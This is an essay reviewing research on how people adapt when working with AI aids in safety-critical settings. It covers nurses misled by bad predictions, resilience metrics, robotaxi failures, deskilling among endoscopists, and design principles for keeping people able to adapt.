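Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, compared two assistants built on language models that helped participants choose investment funds for a given investor. RecommendAI proposed a set of funds with a short reason for each. ExtendAI asked people to write down their own plan and reasons, then commented on risks or factors the person had overlooked. With ExtendAI, people built slightly better diversified portfolios with fewer trades, and they worried less about whether to trust the AI. But they found RecommendAI gave them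 more new ideas, and they were evenly split on which assistant they preferred.

Choosing funds is very different from landing an aeroplane, and someone in an emergency has no time to write out a plan. The result about when to give advice carries over best. Early advice can anchor people's thinking before they have looked at the problem, while late advice is hard to accept because they have already settled on a plan. Zhang and Reicherts think the best time to give advice is when someone has a rough idea and is still weighing it up.

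The paper also draws on earlier experiments by the same group, in which people relied more on recommendations as they continued to use them, even when the sessions were short and spread out. People handled wrong advice reasonably well on easy decisions but badly on hard ones. This is a problem for support centred on recommendations, because people most want help with hard decisions.

### Nurses and a misleading prediction

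A much larger study measured what happens when the AI is badly wrong. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods, the engineer who proposed graceful extensibility, recruited 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases on a monitoring display and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), everyone saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Different versions of the display added a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, annotations marking the data relevant to the patient's condition, both, or no AI support.

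AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when the predictions were most misleading.

A fall can exceed 100 per cent because the researchers measured changes in concern against the usual gap between emergency and non-emergency patients. Suppose that without AI a nurse rates emergencies at 7 and other patients at 4, a gap of 3. If a misleading prediction lowers the rating of an emergency patient from 7 to 4, concern has fallen by 100 per cent, and the nurse is no more worried about this patient than about a non-emergency one. A fall of 120 per cent would lower the rating to 3.4.

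The algorithm got some cases wrong that participants handled easily on their own, and its misleading predictions swayed them on those cases. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. This result counts against the common hope that people will catch a machine's mistakes if it shows them the evidence. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker influence, both helpful and harmful, which resembles the effect of the red highlights on the pilots.

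The study provides little evidence about experts. Most of the participants were undergraduates, and 12 nurses are too few to show whether long experience protects people from being misled by a bad prediction. *AI Frontiers* cites research in which years of experience did not reliably predict who would recover from an AI's mistake, but a nurse with 20 years in intensive care might still notice something a student would not. Participants were also reading records of past patients, so they could not order a test or go to the bedside. The experiment is strong evidence about reliance, but it did not measure what participants expected to happen next or what would have changed their minds.

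### Why an average can hide the worst cases

The nurse study is an example of Joint Activity Testing, a method the Ohio State group has developed since 2020. Testers choose a range of difficult cases, including some where the AI does well, some where it is mediocre and some where it fails. People work through the cases with and without the AI. The testers then look at how people's performance changes as the AI gets better or worse, rather than combining the results into one score.

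Some arithmetic shows what a single score can conceal. Suppose a prediction improves nurses' judgement by 60 per cent when it is right and worsens it by 110 per cent when it is badly wrong, and that it is badly wrong for five patients in 100. The average change is

0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 110 = +51.5 per cent.

A hospital that saw only this average would probably buy the tool. The average would stay positive until the tool misled nurses about more than 35 patients in 100.

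The fault arguably lies with this particular average, which treats every change in judgement as equally important. A nurse who becomes slightly more concerned about a patient they were already watching may do nothing differently, while too little concern about an emergency can kill. In this example, the tool does more harm than good if a loss of judgement matters more than about ten times as much as a gain of the same size. Joint testing supplies only some of the numbers for that calculation. Testers choose how many bad predictions to include, so someone still has to find out how often the AI is badly wrong on a real ward, which may vary between hospitals.

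Joint testing is also slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone, and most of the group's earlier studies had only 20 to 30 participants. The method's developers are creating software to make it easier, so they have an interest in its adoption. Still, testing only the algorithm or only the nurses would not have uncovered the problem.

### Scoring how well people hold up

A nurse who follows one bad AI prediction may learn from it and ignore the next. To measure this, researchers have to track people over time. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes a score for how much of their performance people keep when an AI gets worse.

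Let q₀ be a person's performance before the change and q(t) their performance at a later time t. Their relative performance is

p(t) = q(t) / q₀.

The loss at each moment is 1 − p(t), or zero if they are doing at least as well as before. Liu averages the loss over the period of observation to get L, and the resilience score is

FR = 1 − L.

A score of 1 means the person lost no performance. Because the formula averages over time, it distinguishes a brief lapse from a lasting one. Someone who falls to 40 per cent of their usual performance for one of five periods and then recovers scores 0.88, while someone who stays at 40 per cent throughout scores 0.4.

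Liu applied the score to an existing experiment in which people solved 30 chess problems with an AI adviser. For one group, the adviser was right 80 per cent of the time for the first 20 problems and then, without warning, 20 per cent of the time for the last ten. Before the change, people's final answers were right 69.6 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell to 20.8 per cent over the next five problems, about what they would have scored by copying the adviser, and recovered to 32.8 per cent over the last five. These figures are 0.30 and 0.47 of the earlier accuracy, so the average loss is about 0.615 and the score is 0.385. The accuracy of the answers people gave before seeing the advice hardly changed, so they had not become worse at chess. Of the 48 people whose scores Liu could calculate individually, only four got back to 90 per cent of their earlier level within ten problems.

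The score does not separate the loss of good advice from the harm done by bad advice, and this weakness matters for design. People's performance before the change benefited from good advice, so anyone who lost that help would score below 1, even if they spotted the problem at once and ignored the adviser from then on.

Liu's other measure can. It takes only the cases where the AI was wrong and compares people's answers before and after they saw its advice:

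change = share right after advice − share right before advice.

In a study of art judgements with 244 participants, wrong advice cut the share of right answers from 51 to 34 per cent. Among 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology, wrong advice about skin conditions cut the share from 51 to 44 per cent. Experience may explain the smaller fall, but the tasks and the people differed in too many ways to be sure. Participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which is known to reduce overreliance, so the results probably understate the harm in ordinary use.

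In the art study, people who performed better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right, because some of them were ignoring it. Liu therefore wants testers to report performance in both cases, so that a design does not look resilient merely because it discourages people from using the AI. In another of the five studies Liu reanalysed, a tutorial made people better at judging their own performance, but they coped with misleading advice no better than before.

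These measures would let designers compare two versions of a tool under the same failure. The pilot experiment made such a comparison, but with only one flight. Like the nurse study, these measures concern reliance. A chess player who recovers may have formed a new expectation about the adviser or may just have stopped listening, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

### Help with imagining what comes next

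Interviews with ship navigators offer some evidence about mental simulation. In *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022), navigators saw the system as an advisory tool for visualising how traffic might develop, which most navigators find difficult at present. This difficulty is plausible, since Klein estimates that people can imagine only about three moving parts at once, and a busy shipping lane has many more. But the study recorded opinions and did not measure whether navigators foresaw trouble any sooner with the system.

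Bumann (2024), in *Captains don't navigate with a keyboard*, draws lessons from two years of developing an AI aid for ships rather than from a controlled trial. One is that such an aid can be useful without accounting for everything around the ship, presumably because the navigator can supply the rest. The Hamburg flight is a reason for caution, since the researchers had told the pilots what the software left out, and six of the eight who received recommendations still overlooked the traffic. Bumann also found that explanations of the AI's output were of limited use to people who often decide under time pressure, and that trials at different levels of realism helped reveal knowledge that navigators could not easily put into words.

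In *Autonomy aweigh*, Zoubir (2025) studied route planning with 48 experienced seafarers in a simulator and 20 online. The seafarers wanted software to gather and analyse information but people to choose the route. This matches what many of the pilots said, though preferences do not show which arrangement works better.

Emilie Roth and others developed tools for the military transport planners whose machine-generated options were usually out of date. These tools let planners change the problem being solved as well as the solution. *Designing collaborative automated planners for dynamically changing environments* (Truxler, Roth and colleagues, 2012) describes a scheduler that shows available resources against total demand over time, so planners can see where they will run short and revise their priorities.

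A later tool simulated whole plans. The simulation needed far more detail than planners had when a request first arrived, so the developers wrote software to turn a rough description into a detailed one (Roth, Depass and colleagues, 2017, *Designing Collaborative Planning Systems*). Planners could then try out an idea while it was still vague, much as the rescue officer imagined lifting the driver out through the roof. But the software has to make assumptions about what the planner does not know, and the planner may not realise that the result depends on one of them.

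These tools come closer than anything else in this section to supporting mental simulation directly. Most of the evidence that they improve plans comes from their developers, who call them successful in *Beyond Levels of Automation*. An independent comparison would be more convincing, but comparisons of planning aids have not always found one option to be best overall. *Human-automated planner collaboration in complex resource allocation decision support systems* (2010) tested three ways of pairing people with an automated planner on a military task, and none was best on every measure.

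Faster machines may also make stale options less of a problem, because they can produce new ones. In a US Air Force experiment reported by Breaking Defense (2025), AI tools that developers had built in two weeks produced plans quickly, but some of the plans would not have worked, and officers had to check them. In a later experiment, the best of several tools was faster than military planners and made fewer errors, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Air Force training does not usually cover the scenario used, so the planners had little relevant experience. The result is a strong argument for letting machines draft plans. It does not show how best to support the officer who has to change the plan an hour later, because the experiment compared people with machines rather than two ways of helping people.

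### Help with finding out

Support for acting to gather information has the least evidence. Zhang, Feger and colleagues describe two medical designs that come close to it. Hospitals already use software that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis and raises an alarm when the risk exceeds a certain level. Another research team proposed that the software also suggest which laboratory tests would most reduce doctors' uncertainty about what will happen to the patient. These tests would serve the same purpose as the leak test in the alarm example, with the software suggesting a test and the doctor deciding whether it is worth running.

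The other design helps pathologists look for tumours in very large images. It marks suspicious areas without showing the estimated likelihood of a tumour, and the pathologist makes the diagnosis. Its developers set it to miss as little as possible, which causes more false alarms, so a pathologist who finds nothing in any of the marked areas can be fairly confident that the rest of the image is clear.

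Some pilots in the diversion experiment invented a test. When the software did not recommend the airport they favoured, they relaxed its criteria one by one to see what would change. This was quick, took little effort and was easy to undo. The test worked for one pilot, who reconsidered his choice when no change he made got the software to recommend it. Others adjusted the criteria until the software recommended their favourite, and then took the recommendation as confirmation that they had been right.

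## Whether human adaptation is still needed as AI improves

A pilot who relaxes the software's criteria one by one to see what changes assumes that the software may be wrong, and it is wrong less often as it improves. Some argue that AI now handles unfamiliar situations well enough that the person working with it mainly adds delay and error. Others argue that surprises will always occur, and that people notice and care about things outside the machine's data.

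### How well AI handles the unfamiliar

Forecasting is a fair test of unfamiliar situations because the answers do not exist yet. The forecasting site Metaculus compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The choice of bots also matters a good deal, since a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points.

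The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes a similar claim about people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores in that comparison all date from one round in 2024. This objection does not apply to the Metaculus result, because people and bots competed in the same season.

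A second test is closer to what experts do when they act to get information. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. It used eight problems in AI research and 24 experts, with at least two experts for each problem. The model or expert described each experiment in words, and the same coding agent carried it out, with up to 40 hours of computing time in total. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that ratio, if the expert needed 23 hours of computing to reach a certain score, the model would need about ten.

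An earlier model, Opus 5.0, behaved rather like Klein's experts when the researchers made it think for longer between experiments. It often wrote a numerical prediction for the next result and listed what would make it abandon the experiment. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38 per cent, though the data are also compatible with no gain.

The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest first measured how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. They usually changed one thing at a time, which the pilots at Kegworth did not do. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result and tended to combine several training runs into one.

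Neither test is much like making decisions in a burning building. Forecasters answer a written question and do not have to act on their answer. The experiments in *TasteVal* are cheap and harmless and produce a clear score, and whoever designs them has up to five days to learn from the results, so they meet most of the conditions that make testing practical. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The fall could be due to chance, since there were only four problems, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts had worked with the scores. None of the problems required anyone to coordinate with others in real time.

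A fire commander also has to work out what the problem is, and here the results for AI are weaker. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs, against an estimated 77 per cent for another researcher and 50 per cent for guessing. Because answers are scored against human preference, a model with better judgement than the researchers could be marked wrong. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. These weaknesses may not last, as the efficiency of the best models on *TasteVal* has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

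### Whether people improve on the machine

Even if people can do something AI can't, it does not follow that adding a person improves the result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured the effect of the combination as

g = (average score together − average score of the better one alone) / standard deviation.

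Overall, people with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. That would be 2.3 points on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. They performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

Human-AI combinations outperformed both people and AI alone when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. They identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If they are right, better AI will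 make more tasks like the hotel reviews, where adding a person lowers accuracy. This is the best experimental argument for taking people out.

The pattern has held since generative AI arrived. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and read the newer studies, and checked samples of the agents' work by hand. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of those results included a test of the AI alone, and in these the combination did worse than the better of person alone and AI alone, by 0.35. One exception is *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), in which people working with GPT-4o, now an old model, outperformed GPT-4o alone and improved even on questions it could not solve by itself.

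The people in these experiments had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and finds that only ten told participants how their decisions turned out. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases with no practice. When the AI explained its answers and people also got feedback, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (g = 0.30), though the true difference could be zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse (g = −0.31). The studies differed in other ways too, so feedback may not be the cause, though it is a plausible one because skilled intuition depends on feedback. But a nurse or pilot working with a very reliable machine would get little feedback on its failures,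 because it would rarely fail.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The losses are therefore evidence mainly against that arrangement. People and AI can work together in other ways. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only one kind because people and AI made different mistakes. The 2026 update also found better results where people and AI handled separate parts of a task, although this too is only a correlation.

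### Robotaxis in a blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

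The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that more than 1,500 of the taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes, and taxis got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

Supporters of either position can use this case. The cars already had a workable rule for dark signals, and waiting for a person delayed them. Waymo's remedy is to give its cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed "more decisively". However, Waymo did not report how often a remote employee had told a car not to go. If that almost never happened, the check mostly added delay. If one answer in a thousand prevented a collision, removing the check could lead to about one more collision for every thousand requests eliminated.

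Staffing also contributed to the backlog. Suppose 1,500 cars each send helpers one question every ten hours, for a total of 150 questions an hour. Ten helpers who spend two minutes on each question can answer 300 an hour, so they are idle half the time. In a blackout, each car sends a question every hour, for a total of 1,500. After the first hour, a new question has 1,200 ahead of it and waits four hours. To keep up, the company could hire 40 more helpers or have the cars send questions a fifth as often.

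A small pool of remote operators works well as long as cars need help at different times, but a blackout affects all the cars at once. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings called for regulation of how companies use remote help.

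More remote helpers might not have cleared every jam. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone would have had to move particular cars first. A remote helper who deals with one car at a time may not see that the order matters.

People also acted that day without a request from any car. Police directed traffic by hand. City officials urged residents to stay off the streets to leave room for emergency crews, and Waymo then suspended its service and told its cars to park. Crossing a junction correctly does not prompt a car to check whether it should be on the road at all. A current language model that followed the news could perhaps have recommended the suspension, but someone would have had to assign it that task beforehand.

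In the blackout, the cars at least detected their own uncertainty. A worse case occurred in the same city in October 2023, when another driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Engineers Cruise hired to investigate concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised they had hit something and checked before driving on. But remote help would have been useless, because the car did not request it and the manoeuvre took only seconds. The case supports improving sensors and software at least as much as keeping people in reserve.

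### Whether surprise ever runs out

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that better technology will not eliminate surprises in power grids, transport and other vital systems. These systems depend on one another, so a small fault can spread in ways nobody modelled, and some crises make no sense even in hindsight. Sharma and Pursiainen would let machines act alone where people are too slow, such as when balancing a power grid within milliseconds. They want a person to approve each major step in restoring service after a failure, and people to set the machine's goals and limits in an unexpected crisis.

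Their argument is conceptual and includes no new data. It is convincing about surprise, but surprise affects people too, and Sharma and Pursiainen accept that stress and overload impair human judgement in a crisis. Keeping people in the system is worthwhile only if they handle surprises better than the machine does, by enough to outweigh the drawbacks of having them there the rest of the time.

Some invented numbers show what the dispute depends on. Suppose an AI alone handles 99 per cent of ordinary cases correctly and 40 per cent of unfamiliar ones, while a person working with it handles 97 and 70 per cent. Taking the person out gains 2 points on ordinary cases and loses 30 on unfamiliar ones. If f is the share of cases that are unfamiliar, the AI does better alone when

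2 × (1 − f) > 30 × f,

which means when f is below about 6 per cent. Most workplaces would probably meet that condition. But if a failure in an unfamiliar case does ten times as much harm, the 30 becomes 300 and the limit drops to about 0.7 per cent. If the AI then improves from 40 to 60 per cent on unfamiliar cases, the limit rises again, to about 2 per cent.

Both positions can therefore be right about different jobs, and the answer for any one job can change as AI improves. The machine's success rate in situations nobody foresaw is the hardest figure to obtain, because testers can only use situations they have thought of. The person's success rate may not stay at 70 per cent. If it fell to 50 per cent because the person was out of practice, the limit would rise to 2 per cent, just as it did when the AI improved.

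### Losing the skill

The best-known evidence that AI can erode an expert's skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it.

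In the three months before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months afterwards, when they worked without the software, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex.

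The fall is unlikely to be chance, but loss of skill may not explain all of it. There were 1,382 examinations after the change, with and without the software, against 795 before it, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Even with the software on, they found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided a few months earlier. Trials generally show that such software increases detection, so this low figure suggests that the patients or the workload had changed as well. It could also mean that the software made up for only half of what the doctors had lost. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

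The doctors may also have become less attentive without losing skill. Someone used to software drawing a box around each growth may search less actively when the software is off. That habit might disappear after a week without the software, whereas a lost skill could take months to rebuild. The study did not follow the doctors long enough to distinguish between these explanations.

A decline in doctors' unaided skill would harm patients only when the software breaks down or meets a growth it does not recognise, because the hospital would then fall back on the doctor. The doctors in the Polish study were still examining patients regularly. A remote helper or control-room supervisor who takes over only a few times a year has far less practice, so the Polish result, if it is real, probably understates the problem for people kept in reserve.

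Regular work without the software would be an obvious remedy, but doctors might miss more adenomas. In the Polish centres, they found adenomas in about 3 more patients per hundred with the software than without it. If that difference is real, which is uncertain from these numbers, a doctor who practised unaided on ten patients a day would miss adenomas in one additional patient every three or four days. Practice on recorded examinations or in a simulator would avoid this risk.

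Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, blame loss of skill partly on the passive role of supervisors. They propose splitting a large AI system into many small agents, each with one easily understood job, and leaving strategy and priorities to the person. On a railway, one agent might list the trains that a blocked line affects, but a person would choose how to reroute them. They have not yet built or tested such a system. The Polish doctors handled the camera themselves and made every diagnosis, so they were not passive supervisors. The software took over only part of the searching, but their results at searching still got worse. A railway controller who no longer works out which trains are affected might likewise become slower at it, even while still deciding where to send every train.

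## Design principles for supporting human adaptation

Leaving the final decisions to a person does not by itself preserve that person's skill. Research on expert decisions and on AI advice suggests seven principles for designers who want people to be able to adapt:

1. Show what the AI expects to happen next and what would count against it.
2. Signal early when the situation leaves the range the AI handles well.
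3. Let people enter, alter and compare their own "what if" runs.
4. Provide cheap, reversible tests, with the time and authority to use them.
5. Let tasks move between people and machines, and always show who or what currently holds each one.
6. Show the real limits of the work as well as the procedure.
7. Keep people practised, with feedback on their decisions.

Most of these principles are inferences from how people work, so there is usually better evidence that a problem exists than that the proposed feature solves it.

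### Expectations and warnings

A sepsis tool that recommends fluid could also make a timed prediction, as the officer at the plastics factory did about the smoke, so that staff know what to look for and when. It might display a note that blood pressure should rise within 15 minutes, and that a patient who shows no change by then may have a different problem.

The sign has to distinguish one explanation from another. Suppose the tool's reading of the patient has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and that blood pressure fails to rise in 10 per cent of patients when the reading is right. If it fails to rise in 15 per cent of patients when the reading is wrong, seeing no rise lowers the chance that the tool is right only to 61 per cent, which would hardly change the treatment. If it fails to rise in 80 per cent of patients when the reading is wrong, the chance falls to 23 per cent. Designers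 can use cognitive task analysis to ask experts which signs best distinguish between explanations.

Interviews provide good evidence that experts rely on expectations about what should happen and when, but not that they would use a machine's expectations. Nurses who saw a misleading prediction next to data that contradicted it were still misled. A stated expectation might work better because it gives people a set time to look again, though that is a guess. It also gives them one more thing to read, and they may adopt the machine's expectation instead of forming their own.

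Supervisors are known to be slow to notice when automation has failed, a weakness that early warnings address. Software can compare the present case with its training data, so a hospital display might report that a patient is younger than anyone in that data. This comparison reveals only differences that the software can measure. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, argue that a display must make a mismatch between the machine and the world visible even when the machine has not detected one. Their example is a driverless vehicle whose muddy sensors may register obstacles on a clear road. They recommend showing the machine's interpretation next to other information about the world, so that a person can see when they disagree.

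The main drawback of a warning is false alarms. Suppose that 5 cases in 1,000 fall outside the AI's range, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the ordinary cases. Only about one in 12 of its 54 or so alarms will be correct. Staff will probably learn to ignore it. If engineers could cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5 per cent and still catch 90 per cent of the real cases, nearly half the alarms would be correct, but a stricter detector usually misses more of them.

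### Trying things out

People can keep only about three moving parts in mind when they imagine how a plan will turn out, but software can track far more. An ambulance dispatcher could enter a fact the software doesn't have, such as a closed bridge, run the plan again and compare the two results side by side. *A Beautiful Mind* (Koon, 2025) argues for tools of this kind, which it calls "directable" and "exploratory". Its best argument is that engineers don't have to foresee every complication if users can steer the analysis.

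Koon presents no data. The closest evidence comes from the military transport planners, whose simulation tools did well according to the people who built them. "What if" runs take time, depend on assumptions the user may not see, and can be misused, as when some pilots adjusted the criteria until the software's answer matched their own. A visible list of every run would make it harder to remember only the favourable one.

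A simulated run can show only what follows from its model, so people sometimes need to try things on the real system. A control could return to its old setting after ten minutes unless the operator confirms the change. The display could show the countdown next to the reading the operator needs to watch. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues likewise want AI for power grids, railways and air traffic to help operators explore safely in the real world and get immediate feedback. The automatic return needs care because it could surprise an operator who is busy with something else.

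Of the seven principles, supporting reversible tests has the weakest evidence, which comes mostly from incidents and theory. Formal models show that a test's benefits can outweigh its drawbacks, but not that staff under pressure will choose good tests. The organisation also has to fund spare capacity. Staff on a ward without a spare bed cannot watch a patient for an hour before deciding whether to send them home. Managers have to decide beforehand which tests staff may run without asking, because software cannot give them that authority.

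### Who holds the task, and what limits the work

Field studies of aircraft carriers and crisis teams show that people reassign tasks among themselves when conditions change. There is much less evidence that people and machines can do this together, and if they try, everyone has to know who is doing what. A dispatcher's screen could show which person or system is assigning the ambulance for each emergency call, and a transfer to a person would take effect only when that person accepted it.

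Jalaeian and colleagues want the automation to always show its current mode and the conditions that will change it. They also point out that people need enough spare time to take a task back. A dispatcher handling 20 other calls may have the right to take over but not the time, and will still be blamed if the machine makes a mistake. The extra step at each handover takes time, and engineers have to test every additional arrangement.

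Displays that show the limits on what people can do help when the procedure no longer fits the situation. For example, a pilot's map could shade the area the aeroplane can reach with its remaining fuel, so that a pilot who has to leave the planned route sees at once which airports are still options. Engineers call this ecological interface design. Mussi and colleagues recommend it because it shows people the physical and organisational constraints on their work, which apply whether a person or a machine is acting.

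This principle has better experimental support than most of the others, because people have performed better with this kind of display than with conventional ones. Those results do not show that the advantage persists when an AI is also giving advice. People may also use up a safety margin once they can see it, as Rasmussen warned.

Finding out what the limits are takes the most effort. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects from a University of York programme on the safety of AI and autonomous systems. Only one had used a method for understanding the wider work system. Its team observed and interviewed Welsh Ambulance Service staff before recommending how to use an AI tool there. The projects all came from one programme, so they may not represent industry. But they were about safety, so one might expect them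 to study the work more often than most projects do.

### Practice with feedback

Of these design principles, varied practice has the clearest trial evidence, from the Dutch simulator study of airline pilots. The colonoscopy study adds a reason to practise without the AI. A control room could hold a monthly session in which staff handle recorded incidents unaided, then learn how each incident turned out and how experts would have reasoned.

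*Naturalistic Decision Making Tools* (Klein, 2020) lists several ways to run such sessions besides ShadowBox, including tactical decision games, in which people work through a series of short problems. In another method, an employee and a reviewer separately list the employee's decisions of the past year and judge how good each one was. This avoids punishing someone for a sound decision that turned out badly. But feedback that comes up to a year later is too slow to teach people to recognise cues, so this method suits planning better than emergencies.

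Practice takes people away from their work. If each of a control room's 40 controllers practices for four hours a month, that adds up to 1,920 hours a year, more than one full-time job.

### How published guidelines compare

Jalaeian and colleagues published their set in December 2025. It contains 14 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for "joint activity", meaning work to which people and machines both contribute. Two of the three researchers, Morey and Rayo, had also run the experiment on nurses and misleading predictions. Half of the heuristics correspond to one of the seven principles:

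| Principle | Closest joint activity heuristic |
|---|---|
| Expected events and contrary signs | Predictable automation behaviour; data in context |
| Early warning | Conveying system anomaly and misalignment |
| "What if" runs | Global explanations, which let users change the inputs |
| Reversible tests | None |
| Movable tasks with a visible holder | Modulating involvement; clarity in modes |
| Limits of the work | Displays that match real-world complexity |
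| Practice and feedback | None |

The principles and the heuristics match less closely than they appear to in the table. "Predictable automation behaviour" means that users can predict what the machine will do, but an expert also needs a prediction about the fire or the patient. The principles on reversible tests and practice have no counterpart because the heuristics are about displays, while these two principles depend largely on managers.

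The researchers drew the heuristics from a review of 120 articles. Eight practitioners tried an early version on five designs, and another 13 then each used a revised version to rate two technologies. These trials improved the wording and showed where designers had trouble applying the heuristics. They did not measure whether a display that follows the heuristics helps anyone work better, and Jalaeian and colleagues say this still needs testing.

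Aviation has a much longer list. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, sets out 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. The case for preparing so thoroughly is that a series of accidents involving automation followed when aircraft makers replaced dials with computer screens, and AI may develop too fast for the industry to learn from experience again.

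Design teams applied the requirements to three prototypes. One helps a lone pilot recover after a sudden shock, another helps a crew choose a new destination, and the third does repetitive tasks for a control tower unless the controller vetoes them. The teams found the requirements acceptable and could use them on both early and more mature designs. This suggests the list is convenient to use, but it isn't evidence that the list improves aviation safety. The list's main advantage over seven general principles is that an inspector can check a design against specific requirements. It also covers staff competence and the way organisations work, which the joint activity heuristics largely leave out.

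Klein's list includes the "Artificial Intelligence Quotient" (AIQ), a set of tools meant to improve operators' knowledge of the particular AI system they use. It also includes rating scales that Robert Hoffman and others developed for AI that explains itself. The scales cover trust, satisfaction with an explanation, the quality of the explanation, and the user's understanding of the system. Researchers measure understanding by calculating the percentage of concepts and claims in the user's explanation of the system that also appear in an expert's explanation.

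One measure of how well a nurse understands a sepsis tool is the share of the nurse's claims about it that appear in an expert's account. A nurse who makes ten claims, six of which are in the account, scores 60 per cent, while a nurse who makes a single correct claim scores 100. The measure therefore needs a second figure, the share of the expert's claims that the nurse included. For adaptation, asking the nurse to predict which patients the tool will get wrong would be more useful. Klein calls his memo a quick survey and does not report how well any of the tools it covers work.

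### Conflicts between good principles

Early warnings conflict with another joint activity heuristic, that machines should interrupt people as little as possible. Jalaeian and colleagues rank displays by how forcefully they intervene. The mildest only show information. Stronger ones highlight it, recommend an action, interrupt the user or stop the user's work, and the strongest take control. This ranking suggests a compromise in which a weak sign that the AI is outside its range could change a marking on the screen, and only a strong sign with little time left would interrupt the user. But even highlighting can sway people, as it did the nurses and the pilots.

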